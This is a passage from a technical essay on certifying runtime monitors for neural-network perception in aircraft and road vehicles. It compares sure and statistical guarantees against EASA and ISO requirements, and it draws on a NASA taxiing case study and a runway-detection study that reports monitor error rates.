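- *LM-04* asks for "quantifiable generalization guarantees". Generalization means performance on new inputs, so a guarantee about recorded inputs cannot satisfy this objective, however certain it is.
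- *LM-06* asks applicants to document optimizations such as converting the network to lower-precision numbers, and to assess the effects. For a monitor, such a conversion means rebuilding the record.
- *SRM-01* asks applicants to decide whether the other evidence about the network is sufficient or whether they need additional risk mitigation. A monitor is one form of mitigation.

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues preferred the sure guarantee because probabilistic claims are hard to certify. LM-04 is the hardest requirement to reconcile with this argument, because in it the European authority asks for a quantified claim about generalization. A monitor can supplement that claim but can't replace it.

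Later guidance puts more weight on the operational design domain. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) lists DM-08 and LM-16 among the objectives that require applicants to define the domain rigorously and verify it. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the learned component needs its own design domain that captures the conditions under which it must operate. An assessor can therefore ask whether the recorded patterns represent that domain, which soundness does not establish.

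### Road vehicles: when nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. However, when a network classifies a scooter as a car, the hardware and software may all be working as designed. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain that a different standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from performance limitations and from incomplete or wrong specifications. Most errors of a perception network fall under ISO 21448.

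ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Unseen-pattern warnings can help them find unknown ones. If a car saves each image that triggers a warning, an engineer may find among them a kind of vehicle that nobody thought to include in the tests. When the warnings are used this way, a false alarm only takes up storage and the time needed to review an image.

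ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles within the framework of the older standards. A year earlier, Bensalem and colleagues had complained that existing guidelines and standards offered only high-level principles and left concrete methods open to interpretation. This lack of detail lets developers propose an activation monitor, but they must then justify how much it contributes to safety.

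ISO 26262 illustrates what such a justification could look like. For hardware, engineers get credit for a safety mechanism according to the share of faults it covers, and at the strictest level the design must prevent or control 99% of the faults that could directly violate a safety goal. The digit monitor of 2018 at γ = 2 caught about 16% of the network's errors, so an assessor judging it by coverage would give it little credit, even though its guarantee is certain. The comparison is loose, because a misclassification is not a hardware fault.

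### The case for the sure guarantee

The 2018 claim is strongest when we consider the monitor as a piece of software. It must warn if and only if the current pattern is absent from the stored set for the predicted class. A developer can trace this requirement to a short lookup routine and test the routine with patterns inside and outside the set, without understanding what the network has learned.

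An assessor can also reproduce every warning. If the monitor warns about an image classified as a stop sign, the log can contain the pattern, the version of the stored set, and the nearest recorded pattern with the image that produced it. Anyone with this record can repeat the comparison and get the same result. A p-value of 0.6% from a statistical detector is equally repeatable, but its interpretation depends on whether the calibration images still represent the images seen on the road.

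EASA considers that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning could apply to the program that builds the stored set of patterns, because running every recorded image through the deployed monitor fully checks that no recorded pattern is missing. A separate count is needed to check that the program did not add far too many.

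A detector that is itself a neural network lacks these advantages. The assessor would need evidence about training data, the training process and behavior on new inputs for the detector as well as for the network it monitors. Cheng and colleagues had such detectors in mind in 2018, and the argument against them is convincing. It is weaker against a detector that applies a fixed threshold to a simple score, because that takes a few lines of code and can also be sound.

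The runtime assurance architecture in ASTM F3269, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft, is based on a similar idea. As He and Schumann describe it, the AI component remains unassured, while a separately certified conventional monitor checks its behavior. If the monitor finds a problem, a switch transfers control to a certified fallback, usually with restrictions on what the aircraft can do. The monitor and the fallback can feasibly be certified because both are simpler than the network.

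An activation monitor fits this architecture less well than a monitor that uses independent sensors. Its lookup software can be trustworthy, but the neuron values it looks up come from the unassured network, so the monitor and the network can fail together.

### What the certified property leaves out

Cheng and colleagues wrote that membership in the stored set can be understood as a "safety property". In formal verification, a safety property is a condition, such as a counter never exceeding ten, whose violation becomes evident after a finite number of steps. It need not involve harm. An assessor told that a monitor detects every violation of a safety property could easily assume more than the guarantee supports.

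The certified property covers only cases where the monitor warns, but in most systems a wrong decision without a warning is more dangerous. After a warning, the system can slow down, use another sensor or hand over to a person, whereas without one it acts on the network's decision. In the landing example, the requirement was to detect a wrong runway position in time. A proof that every reported pattern is new does not limit how many wrong positions go unreported.

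Warnings can also cause harm or waste, depending on the fallback. A car that slows to walking pace on a motorway may endanger the people behind it, and an aircraft that abandons a good approach uses extra fuel and has to fly another one. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that rejects every input makes the network safe but useless. The sound monitor that accepts everything is the opposite extreme, and a certified system has to lie somewhere between the two. Choosing where means choosing error rates, so engineers need statistics to justify the choice.

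Soundness also does not show that the data are complete. Suppose two teams build monitors for the same car, one with images from all seasons and the other with images from summer only. Both monitors are sound and pass the rerun of their recorded images, and their lookup software may be identical. An assessor would have good reason to prefer the first, but only because of evidence about the data. EASA requests such evidence by asking applicants how they selected the data sets and whether the data are representative.

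The summer monitor may warn more often in winter and so reveal the gap, which is a benefit of monitoring. But no guarantee ensures that it will warn, and any warnings would come after the car has entered conditions that nobody prepared it for.

The 2018 paper's phrase "relatively easier" is therefore accurate for the monitor as a component. The whole system is easier to approve only if the verified monitor removes the need for some other evidence, and evidence about misses, availability and data coverage is still needed.

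### The probabilistic view of 2023

Five years after the original claim, Bensalem, Cheng and four colleagues defended a different emphasis. In what they call the "binary" view of safety, engineers determine the boundary within which a system is safe and can then operate it with confidence. In the "probabilistic" view, engineers measure safety by how often failures occur. The researchers advocate the probabilistic view for complex systems with AI because uncertainty about the environment and the algorithms' behavior blurs any such boundary.

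They rank three kinds of guarantee. A deterministic guarantee rules out failures altogether. A probabilistic one rules them out with a certain probability. A statistical one, which they consider weaker than both, bounds the error rate by ε with confidence at least 1 − δ. They call the deterministic guarantee "infeasible in practice" because of environmental uncertainties, and report a lack of practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees. They therefore aim for the statistical guarantee.

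This does not contradict the proof of soundness. The guarantee they consider infeasible is the absence of failures in an open environment, whereas the 2018 guarantee concerns membership in a finite record. The two papers do disagree about what to offer an assessor. The 2018 paper argues for sure guarantees because probabilities are difficult to certify, while the 2023 paper argues for working with probabilities because the environment is uncertain. Cheng co-wrote both papers but may not have changed his mind, since each had several authors. The later position is closer to what the authorities ask for.

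The 2023 paper also connects monitoring to a measure used in safety standards. It defines a network's generalization error as the probability that the network is wrong on an input it receives in operation. This equals the probability of failure on demand, a measure from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. A bound on the network's error rate would therefore be in a unit that safety engineers already use.

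#### Guarantees box by box

To obtain such a bound, Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that uses boxes in a new way:

1. Record the network's internal values for many decisions, noting whether each decision was right.
2. Cluster the values and fit a box around each cluster. A positive box represents correct decisions and a negative box incorrect ones. Boxes that are neither remain uncertain, and the guarantee ignores them.
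3. For each positive or negative box, bound the probability that its verdict is wrong for a new input inside it. This gives an ε and a δ for every box.
4. Estimate how likely a future input is to fall inside one of these boxes at all.
5. Combine the results into a bound for the network in operation.

The monitor accepts a decision whose values lie in a positive box and rejects one whose values lie in a negative box. Unlike the original box monitor, it gives an estimate of how often accepted decisions are wrong.

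Suppose 1,000 held-out images fall into one positive box and the network classifies all of them correctly. The upper limit on the error rate inside the box is then 0.46% at 99% confidence, the same as in the earlier example of 1,000 images without a warning. If there are 100 such boxes and the engineers want all the limits to hold together with 99% confidence, each box may use only a hundredth of the permitted δ, and its limit rises to 0.92%. With 1,000 images in each box, this takes 100,000 held-out images. A box with only 20 images and no errors has a limit of about 21%, even before allowing for the other boxes.

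As with separate calibration for day and night, a limit that holds in every positive box also holds for all accepted inputs, whatever share of them each box receives. The paper doesn't discuss this advantage.

#### What the scheme leaves unproved

Bensalem and colleagues leave step 5, the combination, as future work. Simple arithmetic does part of this for accepted inputs, as in the example. But their target is the network's error rate over its whole operating distribution, which also depends on inputs that fall into no confirmed box. If 3% of inputs fall outside the confirmed boxes, the network could be wrong on all of them. The system's safety then depends on what the system does for those inputs instead of following the network.

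The source of the sample is also unresolved. The paper suggests using the known points inside each box, but the bounds require held-out points that are representative of the inputs seen in operation, so the 2018 black-swan objection applies here too.

The paper reports no experiment with the scheme, so it is unknown how many boxes a realistic network would need or how many inputs they would cover.

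Finally, a bound on the network's errors does not by itself bound the failures of the whole vehicle. Bensalem and colleagues want a method for propagating statistical guarantees from the component to the system. They note that if perception failures may coincide with failures of other components, an average error rate is not enough, and the analysis needs a guarantee for the particular input. For example, fog can degrade both the camera and the laser sensor at the same time.

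### Keeping an aircraft on the centerline

The case study by He and Schumann at NASA's Ames Research Center is an uncrewed aircraft that taxis down a runway by itself. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading deviation, and a simple controller then steers. The objectives that He and Schumann cite come from guidance for systems that assist people. This aircraft steers without a person, so EASA would probably place it at a higher level of automation.

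Their monitor checks 28 requirements, most of them rules that a pilot or technician would recognize:

- The aircraft must be on the correct runway and stationary when the system starts.
- If it is near the right edge, it must not keep pointing right for more than 10 seconds.
- The network's output must neither freeze nor jump around.
- The camera image must not be too dark, too bright or too blurred.
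- The monitor must not switch back and forth too often between components.

Only one requirement states directly that the network must operate within its trained domain, which is what an activation monitor is meant to check. This requirement is given only as the word "coverage", while most of the others have a logical formula.

The rules are exact, but their thresholds come from statistical experiments. He and Schumann ran the system in a flight simulator, in runs of about three minutes each, and used a learning algorithm to concentrate the tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. They found, for example, that the system worked well around noon but got worse after 2 p.m. The network had been trained on images taken at 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. The monitor therefore permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.

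Conventional verification can show that the monitor compares the clock with these times correctly, but not that the times are right. In the reported results, the last half hour falls within the period when performance drops. Clouds, another season or another runway could move the limit again, and the evidence for the limit comes from a simulator.

The requirements also show how designers give up some detection to keep the system available. He and Schumann let most conditions fail briefly without consequences, because the monitor would otherwise give too many false alarms. In an example from the 2023 conference version, the system can switch to a second network only after the image has been blurred for at least 10 seconds. At 5 meters a second, the aircraft would travel 50 meters in that time.

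Although the monitor is central to the safety argument, the published evaluation concerns the taxiing system. It gives success rates at different times of day and the effect of dirt on different parts of the lens, but not how many failures the monitor detects or how often it interrupts a safe run. An assessor would need both numbers to judge how much risk the monitor removes.

### Finding the runway from the air

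Dario and colleagues do report these numbers, for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They tested three monitors, separately and together:

- The *design-domain monitor* compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, for example a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees.
- The *image monitor* checks whether the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges lie within the usual range of the training images.
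- The *box monitor* compares the network's values for each reported runway with boxes built from correct detections in training.

The 2,212 test images show 79 runways that were absent from the training data. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the reported and true runways is at least 70% of the area they cover together.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
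|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2% | – | – |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

*Results from Dario and colleagues. The first three columns are shares of all images; the last follows from them.*

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right in about 20% of its rejections. The design-domain and image monitors did hardly better. Compliance with the design domain is therefore weak evidence that a particular detection is correct. The design-domain monitor still has a purpose, because an aircraft outside the permitted approach should not rely on the system even when the network happens to be right.

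The box monitor was clearly better than chance but caught only a fifth of the errors. Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 41% of all images. About 18% of the images they accepted contained an error, nearly the same as with the box monitor alone.

One reason for the box monitor's misses is probably that many errors leave it nothing to check. The network's reported precision and recall imply that in at least 220 or so images it found no runway at all, which is about half of the errors. A monitor that examines each reported runway has no values to compare in such an image. (The figures are not perfectly consistent, because a recall of 78.1% with one runway per image implies an error rate of at least 21.9%.)

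The rejections would be a serious problem in flight. At 140 knots, the approach from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles takes about 75 seconds. With ten images a second, the box monitor would reject about 50 correct detections on an average approach. These rejections would come in groups because successive images are similar, but a rule that abandoned the landing after a single rejection would still abandon most landings. A rule that required several rejections in a row would react more slowly to real errors, as in the taxiing case.

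Dario and colleagues then added noise, blur, fog and excess brightness to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them, and the box monitor missed 94% of these errors. The image monitor missed none, but only because it rejected every image. Even with the mildest noise, which left the network right about two-thirds of the time, the image monitor rejected 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable for disturbances that are rare in practice. This is reasonable if the pilot can take over, but much less so if the camera develops a permanent fault and no other system can land the aircraft.

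They conclude that the monitored system is still not available enough for safety-critical use. They also think design-domain monitors can be verified and certified, because most of them check explicit rules. In this experiment, then, the monitor that was easiest to certify was among the least informative about the network's errors.

### Which guarantee supports which claim

A safety argument for a monitored network contains several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

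| Claim in the safety argument | Guarantee or evidence that can support it | What the developers must still show |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never reports a recorded pattern as unseen. | Sure, by construction | The deployed system reproduces the recorded values. |
| The lookup software works as specified. | Conventional software verification | The stored set is the correct version. |
| Inputs within a stated distance of a recorded one trigger no warning. | Sure, by Cheng's Lemma 1 | The calculated bounds are correct, and enough ordinary inputs are that close. |
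| The network gives no specified dangerous output while the monitor is silent. | Sure, if a solver completes the proof | The proof covers the relevant situations, which may depend on a learned component. |
| The monitor warns about at most a stated share of ordinary inputs. | Statistical, with ε and δ | The held-out sample represents operation. |
| The monitor catches at least a stated share of the network's errors. | Statistical, from labeled errors | The errors in the sample resemble those in operation. |
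| The monitor detects every kind of foreign input. | None in general | Tests can cover only the kinds that somebody collected or simulated. |
| The recorded data cover the design domain. | Evidence about data selection and coverage | The definition of the domain includes the conditions that matter. |
| An increase in warnings indicates changed conditions. | Sure for each unseen pattern, statistical for the increase | Chance and dependence between images do not explain the increase. |
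| The whole system meets its target for dangerous failures. | A system-level argument that combines several kinds of evidence | The monitor, the network and the fallback do not fail together too often. |
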